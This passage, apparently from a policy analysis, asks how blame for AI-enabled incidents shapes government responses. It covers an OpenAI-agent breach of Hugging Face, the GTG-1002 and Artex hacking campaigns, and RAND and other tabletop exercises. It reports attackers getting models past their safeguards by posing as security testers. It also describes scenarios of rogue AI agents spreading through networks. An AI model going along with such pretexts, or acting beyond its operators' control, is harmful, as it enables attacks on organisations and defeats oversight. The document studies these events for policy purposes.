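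Moving fast under licensing rules would still be the best choice in that example, with a loss of 20. Fitzpatrick and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted something close to that. The White House preferred speed with voluntary controls, perhaps because it thought an accident was much less likely, as Trump's use of the word "hoax" suggests. People can agree that OpenAI was responsible and still disagree about how much danger the breach revealed.

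### The elections and the polls

Polls are weak evidence of whom the public blamed. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", according to a December Associated Press report on Congress that does not give the sample size. This suggests most people were worried about the pace of the technology, but they might have blamed OpenAI, the government, competition with China or nobody in particular.

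The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, again without a sample size. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their demand for electricity and water. A voter with that concern might never have heard of Hugging Face. The wording also doesn't show whether voters wanted more AI or restrictions on it.

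The ballot measures were more clearly restrictive. Voters approved more than 40 that limit the building of data centres, which AI needs. But they are poor evidence of how people responded to the breach, because local opposition to data centres had its own causes and none of the measures would have contained OpenAI's agents.

Some of the winners had supported restrictions on AI. William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, had campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. Scott Wiener, elected in California, had written several of the state's AI laws. But Fitzpatrick, who wanted guardrails, lost his seat, and midterm elections often go against the president's party. The results made restrictions more likely, whether or not voters intended that, because they changed who would control Congress.

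### Congress in December

The coming change of control in Congress has helped the supporters of the new bills. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, and he hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ended on 3 January. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond.

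Lawmakers still face a president who opposes new rules, and they have not agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws. Some incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special AI committee because it would take over part of their work. Only about four and a half months have passed since OpenAI's statement, so the lack of a law is weak evidence of what Congress will do within the two years Birkland allows.

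Restrictions on selling chips to China have moved faster. A scandal broke in the autumn over reports that Megaspeed, a customer of the American chipmaker Nvidia, had helped to supply restricted chips to China, and that US officials suspected one of its former executives of working for Chinese intelligence. On 16 November the Commerce Department addressed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. A week later it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Leaders of both parties in the House, including Speaker Mike Johnson, supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Johnson had said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

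Legal powers explain part of the difference. The Commerce Department already controlled chip exports, whereas Congress would have to create most of the powers in the Kill Switch Act. But politicians who resisted rules for OpenAI supported the chip rules, even though those also cost an American company money. Restricting an American company appears easier to defend when the restriction keeps its products from China.

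## Chinese-linked attacks using AI: the Claude espionage campaign and Artex

In two other recent cases, people deliberately used AI to break into computer systems, whereas OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. Investigators linked many of the attackers in these two cases to China. In 2025, a group of suspected Chinese spies used Claude, an American AI model. In 2026, a wider range of hackers used Artex, a Chinese-built tool that they ran mostly on Chinese models. Because the suspected rival was the same both times but the technology was not, the two cases offer a rough test of whether it matters whose technology people blame.

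### The Claude espionage campaign

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and reported it in November. It named the group responsible GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Knutsson, in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*, the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, and broke into a few of them. Investigators estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making the main decisions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not exist.

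Both China and the technology could be blamed for the Claude espionage campaign. China was the suspected attacker, but the hackers had misused an American product by falsely claiming to be carrying out authorised security tests. Anthropic, which made the product, was also accusing China and held most of the evidence. The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* reported that the company moved to shut down the operation and notify the victims after noticing it in September. Anthropic therefore had about two months to settle on an explanation before the public heard of the campaign.

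Anthropic blamed Chinese hackers for the Claude espionage campaign, but Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded by calling for regulation of AI in general. In a post quoted in Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), he warned that AI would "destroy us" unless regulating it became "a national priority tomorrow".

Anthropic called for faster AI defences. It argued that the abilities that had helped the attackers also made Claude valuable to defenders, and it urged security teams to start using AI. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this advice, though defenders may well need such tools.

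Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was falling for an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He accused the people behind it of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta was then a leading publisher of these models and stood to lose from such rules. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in October, a month before the report on GTG-1002. The report was an awkward way to seek favourable rules, since it described a failure of Anthropic's own safeguards.

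The House Homeland Security Committee, chaired by Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Another Anthropic official appeared at a hearing in December 2025. Congress passed no new rules for AI developers in response. Trump issued his order against state AI laws that December too, but GTG-1002 does not explain it, because Republicans in Congress had tried to block such laws earlier in the year.

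Neither acceleration nor restriction clearly rose because of the campaign, perhaps simply because so few of the break-ins succeeded.

### Who used Artex

Artex is a program that connects outside AI models to hacking tools. Its developer published it in late July 2026 on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and said it was meant for authorised security testing. Hackers were abusing it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October and denied responsibility for the hackers' crimes, but anyone who had copied it could keep using it. The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer.

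In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of Artex and began selling a commercial version. Microsoft has not linked the company to the attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

The best-known attack hit ConnectWise, an American company whose software other firms use to manage their customers' computers. In October Microsoft blamed a group it calls Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state. Hindustan Times' *IT firm ConnectWise hit by China-linked hackers in targeted global attack* reported that the wider campaign targeted hundreds of organisations, mostly without success. Storm-0940 still gained lasting, high-level access at many of them.

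The security company CrowdStrike found a second Chinese group, Vapor Panda, using Artex from 17 October. It told iTnews that the group had targeted more than 200 organisations in less than a fortnight, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had broken into nine of the organisations and continued working inside their systems.

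Many of the other users were criminals. CrowdStrike attributed attacks on South Korean banks to an individual in China but did not link that person to the state. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reported that South Korean police had arrested seven people over a separate series of attacks. Google's researchers had seen several groups using Artex since late August, including extortion gangs.

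| Suspected attacker | Who identified it | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, aligned with the Chinese state | Microsoft | Hundreds of organisations targeted, including ConnectWise |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries targeted, at least nine breached |
| An individual, probably in China | CrowdStrike | Data on about 67,000 people taken from South Korean banks |
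| A gang of seven suspects | South Korean police | More than 90 organisations attacked, about 8.2 million records stolen |

The counts of targets are much larger than the counts of victims, and news reports sometimes confused them. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) described the ConnectWise attack as enabling access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The FBI's statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), referred only to attempts to log in to them. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 systems that the hackers had compromised.

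In an alert about Artex on 13 November, the FBI warned that people with little technical skill could now run complex attacks on many targets at once, and that some intruders had gained privileged access in under three hours. It also cited a count of more than 1,600 Artex control panels visible on the internet, though the number of installations gives little indication of how many attacks had happened. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), a Vietnamese report, noted that the FBI had not named any government as responsible.

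The FBI did say which AI models the attackers used. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Artex works with Claude and OpenAI's GPT as well as with Chinese models. Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek, were the most common on systems that attackers controlled. The FBI found that these models had no observable safeguards when a user described an attack as a security test. The hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign had used much the same pretence on Claude. The person who attacked the South Korean banks also used Claude's coding tool alongside Artex.

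Later in November, Microsoft named six groups that had used the tool. Three were Chinese, including Salt Typhoon, which breached American telephone companies. Two were North Korean, and the sixth was a criminal group based in Cambodia.

People who blamed "China" for Artex could mean the government's hackers, the engineer who wrote the program, the company selling it, or DeepSeek. In the GTG-1002 case, the rival and the AI's maker were in different countries, and punishing one would not have punished the other. An American politician could blame Artex's makers without blaming any American company.

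### Bessent's case against Chinese models

In a speech at the Heritage Foundation on 12 November, the day before the FBI's alert, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Iran had used a Chinese AI model to carry out a recent cyberattack on France. Hackers had disabled the refrigerators in hundreds of supermarkets and struck the country's public blood bank. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous because they don't have guardrails on", according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*.

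Bessent did not name a Chinese model or offer evidence that the attackers had used one, and he did not mention Artex in his remarks about the attack. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reported that he later told CNBC that all AI attacks were coming from Chinese models. That is false, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and GTG-1002 had used Claude.

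His broader complaint about safeguards has more support, because the FBI reported the same weakness in DeepSeek's models. But that does not show that the weakness caused the attacks. The FBI also mentioned the models' capabilities and low cost, and attackers who lost access to DeepSeek could try to fool another model. Bessent had said in July that Chinese models should meet "the same standard" as American ones. No federal law set such a standard for American models, and the bills that would have come closest were still pending in Congress.

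The French government responded differently from Bessent, who accepted that Iran was responsible but used the attack to criticise Chinese technology. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards. His ministry summoned the Iranian ambassador on 9 November, and he said France would ask other European countries to take measures against Iran, according to European Pravda's *Бессент* (2026). France was responding to the people it believed had carried out the attack, so neither its acceleration score nor its restriction score changed.

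Beijing rejected the American accusations. After Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, the Chinese Embassy in Washington said that China opposed both hacking and "smears and attacks" that used cybersecurity as an excuse. The state-run Global Times published a reply to Bessent, and *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) quoted a Chinese professor who said that Bessent had given no public technical evidence. The newspaper has every reason to defend Chinese companies, but Bessent had in fact given no such evidence.

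Elsewhere in Europe, the authorities mostly gave advice. *It's Going To Get A Lot Worse* (Fu, 2026) lists the European Commission and operators of critical infrastructure in Switzerland among the victims of Artex. By early December, cyber agencies in at least seven countries or blocs had issued warnings, but these did not change either score. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that tools of this kind "trade stealth for speed", which makes them easier to detect, but warned that later versions might be quieter.

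### Restrictions on a rival's technology

American officials were considering action against Chinese models before anyone was abusing Artex. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 20 July 2026) linked the renewed interest in a ban to concerns about cybersecurity and to the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. Officials were also discussing limits on government purchasing and warnings to companies, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

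Bessent began his own campaign that week. On 21 July he threatened sanctions over distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more advanced one. He said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, as MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’* reported. He also suggested requiring companies to tell customers when they used Chinese models. The next day he said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table", according to *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (Güldoğan, 2026). His complaint in July was mainly about theft, but by November he was using cyberattacks to support the position he had already taken.

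By 15 October the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer for distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the United States was instead relying on purchasing bans, technical defences and competition from American models. Some of these measures came from companies, including Anthropic, which had made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning through large numbers of automated requests.

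The disclosure idea returned in November. *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report of 18 November carried by NDTV, described a plan to make US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. Airbnb, for example, used an Alibaba model for customer service. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using Chinese models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan would become a formal rule. The government had still not punished any Chinese AI company.

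Two days later Garbarino's committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. Their investigation had begun with questions to Airbnb and other American companies about their use of the models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the models were already common in the American economy because they were cheap and nearly as good as the best. It recommended building an American alternative, finding out where companies were running Chinese models, and penalizing firms that copied American ones. The foreword compared the problem to Huawei's telephone equipment, which was affordable and worked, so small American carriers kept buying it after Congress warned against it in 2012. Garbarino's committee, which had questioned Anthropic a year earlier about how Chinese spies had misused an American model, was now investigating Chinese model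 makers.

A ban on Chinese models would count as restriction because it would limit how Americans use AI. But it would leave American developers free to build as fast as they liked, and it might bring them more customers and money. A single score for restriction leaves out the most important fact about this kind of measure, which is whose technology the government is limiting.

Suppose that, in the worked example, such a ban cuts a fast-moving government's chance of falling behind from 5% to 4%, doesn't affect the risk of accidents and costs nothing. With nobody to blame, the expected loss falls from 9 units to 8, and after rival blame it falls from 14 to 12. The ban is the best single choice in both cases. After maker blame, licensing the government's own developers is still better, with a loss of 14 against 16 for the ban, and after double blame the two options tie at 20. Adopting both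 measures would reduce the loss further, but a legislature with the time or votes for only one could choose the ban and leave its own companies alone. A real ban would cost something, because American firms use Chinese models to save money, and on these figures any cost would make licensing the better choice after double blame.

A ban would also do little about Artex. Most of the attackers that investigators identified were outside the United States, and an American law would not stop a hacker in China from using DeepSeek. Even inside the country, the government would struggle to stop people from running models they had already downloaded. The disclosure plan is even less suited to the cyberattacks, since knowing which model answers Airbnb's customers does not protect a bank. Both measures make more sense as ways to compete with Chinese companies.

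### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence". The department's memorandum, described by The National Law Review (2026), listed misuse by foreign states first among the dangers, followed by misuse by international criminal organisations and by people or companies committing fraud.

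The task force follows more directly from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced at the start of October, than from Artex. The memorandum made the task force the department's main contact with that body. The announcement came between Microsoft's findings on ConnectWise and the FBI's alert, but the department had dated the memorandum 13 October, before Microsoft publicly blamed Storm-0940. Officials may already have known about some of the abuse, since Li had withdrawn the program five days earlier.

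The task force punishes misuse under existing law, which by itself neither accelerates nor restricts AI development. Its other duties favour American developers. It was to advise on laws that promoted the technology "without burdensome regulation", and it absorbed an earlier AI task force, which the department had set up in January after Trump's order against state AI laws. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "American innovators" would continue to power development, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The same officials were therefore responsible for stopping foreigners from misusing AI and opposing some of the rules on the Americans who built it. This counts as modest political backing for acceleration, but it matched what the administration had wanted for at least a year.

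### The Nvidia affair

The news about Artex also coincided with the Megaspeed scandal. On 29 October The New York Times reported that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying, was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. On 5 November three Republican committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang to attend a private briefing, according to Financial Express' *Inside Nvidia's Jensen Huang Ouster* (2026), and he resigned a week later.

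Blanche said investigators had not determined whether Alice Huang was a spy, and China denied the allegation (*How Jensen Huang fell*, 2026). Like the yellow rain charge, the suspicion could affect policy before anyone had settled whether it was true.

Jensen Huang had influence with Trump, which made him the best-placed opponent of tougher measures against China. *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that Huang thought the panic over Chinese models was backwards. According to NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?* (2026), a former official told The Washington Post that some of Trump's national security team had wanted "to destroy the influence Jensen had over the president". The scandal weakened opposition to a policy these officials already supported.

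The November chip controls are the easiest measures to attribute to the scandal, because Megaspeed had been at the centre of the allegations about smuggled chips. Artex had no comparable connection to chip sales, and its users relied on existing models. New chip limits might slow the next generation of Chinese models, but they would not disable a downloaded copy of Artex.

Even the proposals for chip controls predated the scandal. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require sellers to verify where advanced chips end up. In January 2026, the House passed a bill on renting chips remotely. The scandal seems to have sped up these efforts.

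The two influences on the disclosure plan are harder to separate. Reuters connected the pressure for a tougher stance to the revelations about Huang and did not mention Artex. Bessent had proposed disclosure in July, before either story broke. The attacks could still have persuaded some officials in private, but nothing in the public record clearly shows that they influenced the plan.

| Measure | Earliest known date | Whom it limits | Likely effect on American AI |
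|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Chinese developers | Threatened in July 2026 | Chinese companies | Less competition |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Suggested in July 2026, discussed again in November | American companies that use them | More customers |
| An American alternative to Chinese models | Recommended by the House committees in November 2026 | Nobody | Acceleration, if Congress pays for it |
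| Justice Department task force | Memorandum of 13 October 2026 | Hackers and other lawbreakers | Some political backing |
| Tighter chip controls | Bills since May 2025, new action in November 2026 | Chinese buyers and American chip sellers | A larger lead over China, but lost sales for Nvidia |

None of these measures would restrict how an American developer builds a model. That fits the idea that blaming a rival makes it easier to spare domestic companies, but almost all of them were proposed before the Artex attacks. The clearest direct response to Artex was advice on how to defend against it. Diplomacy may have discouraged a harsher response, because Trump was about to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, and Bessent was due to discuss AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen.

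### New reports in December

The most serious accusation involving Artex emerged on 4 December. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) reported that officials suspected China-linked hackers of using Artex against the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, though some of the intrusions were unconfirmed. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* relayed a report that the breached systems included classified ones.

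If investigators confirm the intrusions, Americans will have a much stronger reason to blame a rival than they had in November, when many of the known Artex attackers were criminals and many of the victims were foreign. Confirmation would also allow a better test of the claim that attribution shapes the response, because the proposals already made by November provide a baseline. New money for American AI or looser rules for its developers would be easier to link to the intrusions than the measures officials had been discussing since July.

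## Exercises and survey experiments

The Hugging Face breach and the Artex attacks differed in much more than their culprits, so it is hard to tell how much attribution shaped the responses. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by inventing the crisis themselves. In a tabletop exercise, a small group plays the officials who respond to it. In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen people different versions of a story and compare their answers.

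### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises about crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, held over two months beginning in the spring of 2025. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security.

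In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

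The players debated the likely culprit in all four runs, and one of their main questions was whether China was involved. They favoured very different responses depending on the culprit.

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
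| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

The players thought the responses to China and to a rogue AI were mutually exclusive. A rapid military mobilisation around Taiwan would look to Beijing like preparation for war. Chinese officials would then be unlikely to open their networks to a joint search for the AI agents, or to believe that Washington wanted their help. But waiting to find out who or what was responsible was also dangerous. Players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action, so they might have to choose a response before investigators had finished.

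The first turn is a better test of the claim about blame, because the players' preferred response changed with the suspect while the harm, 26 deaths, stayed the same. But most of the change was in foreign policy, and neither confronting China nor cooperating with it counts as acceleration or restriction. Attribution can therefore matter a great deal to a government without producing either of the policies the claim predicts.

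Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted ways to shut down infected machines and to fight back. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, for discussing rogue AI. None of the capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues list would require AI developers to have a licence or make them liable for harm. The closest to a restriction was the idea of building shutdown switches into robots and other connected products. The players were unsure how such switches would work, especially in a machine that an attacker already controlled. Two groups discussed the risks to security and civil rights.

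In every run, some players wanted plans to develop and deploy AI quickly for cyberdefence, because they expected that only AI could stop AI-enabled attacks. Anthropic had drawn much the same lesson from the misuse of Claude in 2025. A crisis that people blame on AI can therefore increase demand for it.

However, the second turn only partly tests how people respond when they blame the maker of a technology. The players knew that AI agents had caused the disaster, but they still wanted to find out who had built or owned the agents, and whether the attack was an accident. If nobody controls the machine being blamed, a regulator has no company to punish. The crisis had also become much worse between the turns, so the new culprit was only one reason for the players to change their advice.

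### Measures that do not depend on the culprit

The players looked for "no-regret options", steps they could take whoever was responsible. They would strengthen cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They also saw a need for better peacetime preparation, including backup systems for finance, food and health care and a means of communication that a hostile AI had not already penetrated.

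An invented example shows when such measures are most valuable. Suppose a government has three possible first moves, with these losses:

| First move | Loss if China is responsible | Loss if a rogue AI is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 100 | 20 |
| Strengthen defences and wait | 50 | 50 |

If *p* is the chance that China is responsible, the expected loss is 100 − 80*p* from mobilising and 20 + 80*p* from cooperating. Strengthening defences and waiting is the best choice when *p* is between 37.5% and 62.5%. At even odds, the expected loss is 50 units from waiting and 60 from either mobilising or cooperating. A government that knew the culprit would lose only 20, so a reliable answer from investigators would reduce the expected loss by 30 units. This is why the players wanted the government to be able to trace AI attacks quickly. But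 if further attacks raised the loss from waiting to 65, waiting would never be the best choice.

Most no-regret measures count as neither acceleration nor restriction, but they could still reduce the effect of blame on policy, since a country that can withstand an attack has less need to settle on a culprit in the first week. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) describes a wargame of a conflict with China in which American ports, banks and power lines fail. Ian Mitch, one of its researchers, explains that officials may not know at first whether the failures are connected, let alone who caused them. He recommends deciding in advance what the federal government is allowed to do, so that it can act before it knows the cause. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient and bringing more AI expertise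 into government.

A "no-regret" measure makes sense whoever the culprit is, but it may still be expensive or harmful. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise worried about the wider damage from switching off infrastructure, and they didn't know which systems to unplug first. Companies may also object to the cost. Telephone carriers opposed the American security rules that followed Salt Typhoon, although better passwords would have helped against any intruder.

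### Exercises in which China gains an advantage

In Cyber Surprise, another RAND exercise, players face a rival with a powerful new technology. The Faster, Please newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the results of six sessions held in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which finds and repairs flaws in software. As the flaws disappear, American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies, and Taiwan suffers serious disruption just before a typhoon.

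In the exercise, the evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it. An AI might have escaped its operators' control, or a third party might be exploiting the confusion. The players never determined which explanation was correct, yet many argued for aggressive measures. They considered sabotaging the Chinese system and using their remaining access before they lost it. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model.

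In other exercises, which simulated attacks on the United States, doubt about the attacker had the opposite effect. Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack (Republic of Agora, 2025). Attribution was most uncertain in a game involving Russia.

The difference may come from what the players already knew. In Cyber Surprise, they were certain that China had LING MAO, regardless of who had launched the attacks, and they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. American officials were in a similar position after the Soviet nuclear test of 1949. The exercise is therefore better evidence about the fear of falling behind than about blame for an attack.

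The players' proposals are also hard to score. Stealing a Chinese model could speed up American AI, but sabotage would slow a rival without speeding up anyone. Blaming a rival can therefore lead to a third policy, attacking the other country's programme. RAND has a separate wargame, Breakwater, about when competitors might attack each other's programmes. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) warns that such attacks could lead to armed conflict.

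*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise that involves a rival but no attack. Players learn that China will spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American AI company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, both of which would help American companies build faster.

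The players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or slow down China's. Those who worried most about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had heard the same briefing. This pattern fits the claim, but nobody had been attacked, so blame for a harmful event cannot explain it. The players seem to have formed their views of the danger before the exercise, as Strauss and the physicists had before they argued over the hydrogen bomb.

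RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, a review of 26 games about the economy, describes the same dilemma. Players thought that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, but that the country could lose economic and political ground if it slowed down.

An exercise with members of Congress produced a more defensive set of proposals. On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game with members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the scenario, a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and past Chinese hacking played China. The lawmakers knew who was attacking and had to divide a limited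 number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo.

After the game, CSIS recommended renewing a law on sharing information about cyberattacks, extending grants to state and local governments, and putting security requirements into federal contracts. The contract requirements would be a limited restriction, like the software rules that followed SolarWinds. CSIS also wanted more money for exercises that use AI agents. The game is poor evidence that lawmakers prefer defence to acceleration after blaming China, because they could only decide what to defend.

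### Exercises in which someone misuses AI

The Viral Uplift exercise comes closest to making players choose between blaming a hostile actor and blaming the technology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of the exercise with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped design, causing a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

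A main question for the players was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The answer depended partly on how much AI had added to the danger. If it had only made an existing weapon somewhat easier to produce, stopping particular groups might be enough. If it had made a new kind of weapon possible, leaving the models unrestricted would let the next group try. Two officials could therefore blame the same laboratory for the accident and still disagree about restricting AI.

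The capability players wanted most was better biological surveillance and early warning. Like stronger cyberdefences, this would help regardless of who had made the virus, and even if it had arisen naturally.

The European exercises reveal a different obstacle to restriction. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The players acted as a cabinet whose government had funded and publicly supported FlowGPT, an AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks.

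No rival state was preventing the government from regulating the developer, but an official who blamed the developer would still have reason to hesitate. Acting against it meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise a company it had promoted, and would also damage an asset the government considered strategic. The official would also have too little information to be sure, because the government had no trustworthy way to measure the model's risks itself and had to rely on what the developer chose to report.

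In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and could be downloaded by anyone. The government lost most of its leverage, because restricting FlowGPT would no longer stop the criminals. The same problem arises with the Chinese models that Artex users had already downloaded.

A rival can also encourage people to blame the technology's makers. In a RAND scenario built around this idea, China spreads propaganda about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players in the seven games struggled to tell protest from foreign influence in time to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players found the propaganda worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing.

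RAND's recommendations after these games included worker retraining and credible safety commitments from AI companies, as well as allied export controls. The rival's attack became a reason to address some of the complaints against those companies. A less scrupulous government could use the same attack to dismiss its domestic critics as tools of Beijing.

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran an exercise in Washington that gave participants reason to suspect both the technology and a foreign rival. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the scenario, in which a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory was followed by signs of foreign interference and a report that China may have discovered AGI. The teams argued over how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, complained that there was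 "no plan, no manual" for such a crisis.

### How much the exercises can establish

These exercises are better at showing how people reason than at measuring the effect of blame. RAND designed its scenarios to find gaps in American preparations and did not randomly give some groups a Chinese culprit and others an American company. Its researchers wrote the crisis, supplied possible courses of action and picked out the main themes from notes afterwards. Players can be expected to discuss war with China if the scenario includes a threat to Taiwan.

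The four Robot Insurgency groups were also small, with 14, 13, 12 and 11 members. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the 12 in the third group were junior analysts, whereas all 11 in the fourth had government experience. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, so a difference between two groups could have several causes.

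Even 50 players provide less information than 50 people answering separately, because players in the same room influence one another. Suppose the correlation between answers within a group is 0.3. A group of 12 then provides about as much information as 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.3), or 2.8, people answering separately, and four such groups provide about as much as 11. RAND has since pooled 26 games from five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, in *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*. Pooling makes recurring concerns easier to spot, but it can't isolate the effect of the culprit, because nobody varied the culprit at random.

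Researchers can run wargames as experiments. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, describe games designed to produce large sets of human decisions for statistical analysis. They used an earlier game, SIGNAL, to study whether low-yield nuclear weapons affect escalation, and designed a new one, Tantalus, to study threats in cyberspace. The same approach could test how attribution affects a government's response if many groups played the same crisis and each received a randomly chosen intelligence report about the culprit. Using AI agents to play the foreign government, as in Red Kraken, would make the game cheaper to repeat, but people would still have to play the government whose response the researchers wanted to measure.

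### Survey experiments on cyberattacks

Survey experiments can include far more people than exercises and assign them at random, although each person sees only a brief scenario. In *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* (2021), Snider, Shandler and colleagues showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure. They varied whether the attack killed anyone and asked about support for different cybersecurity policies.

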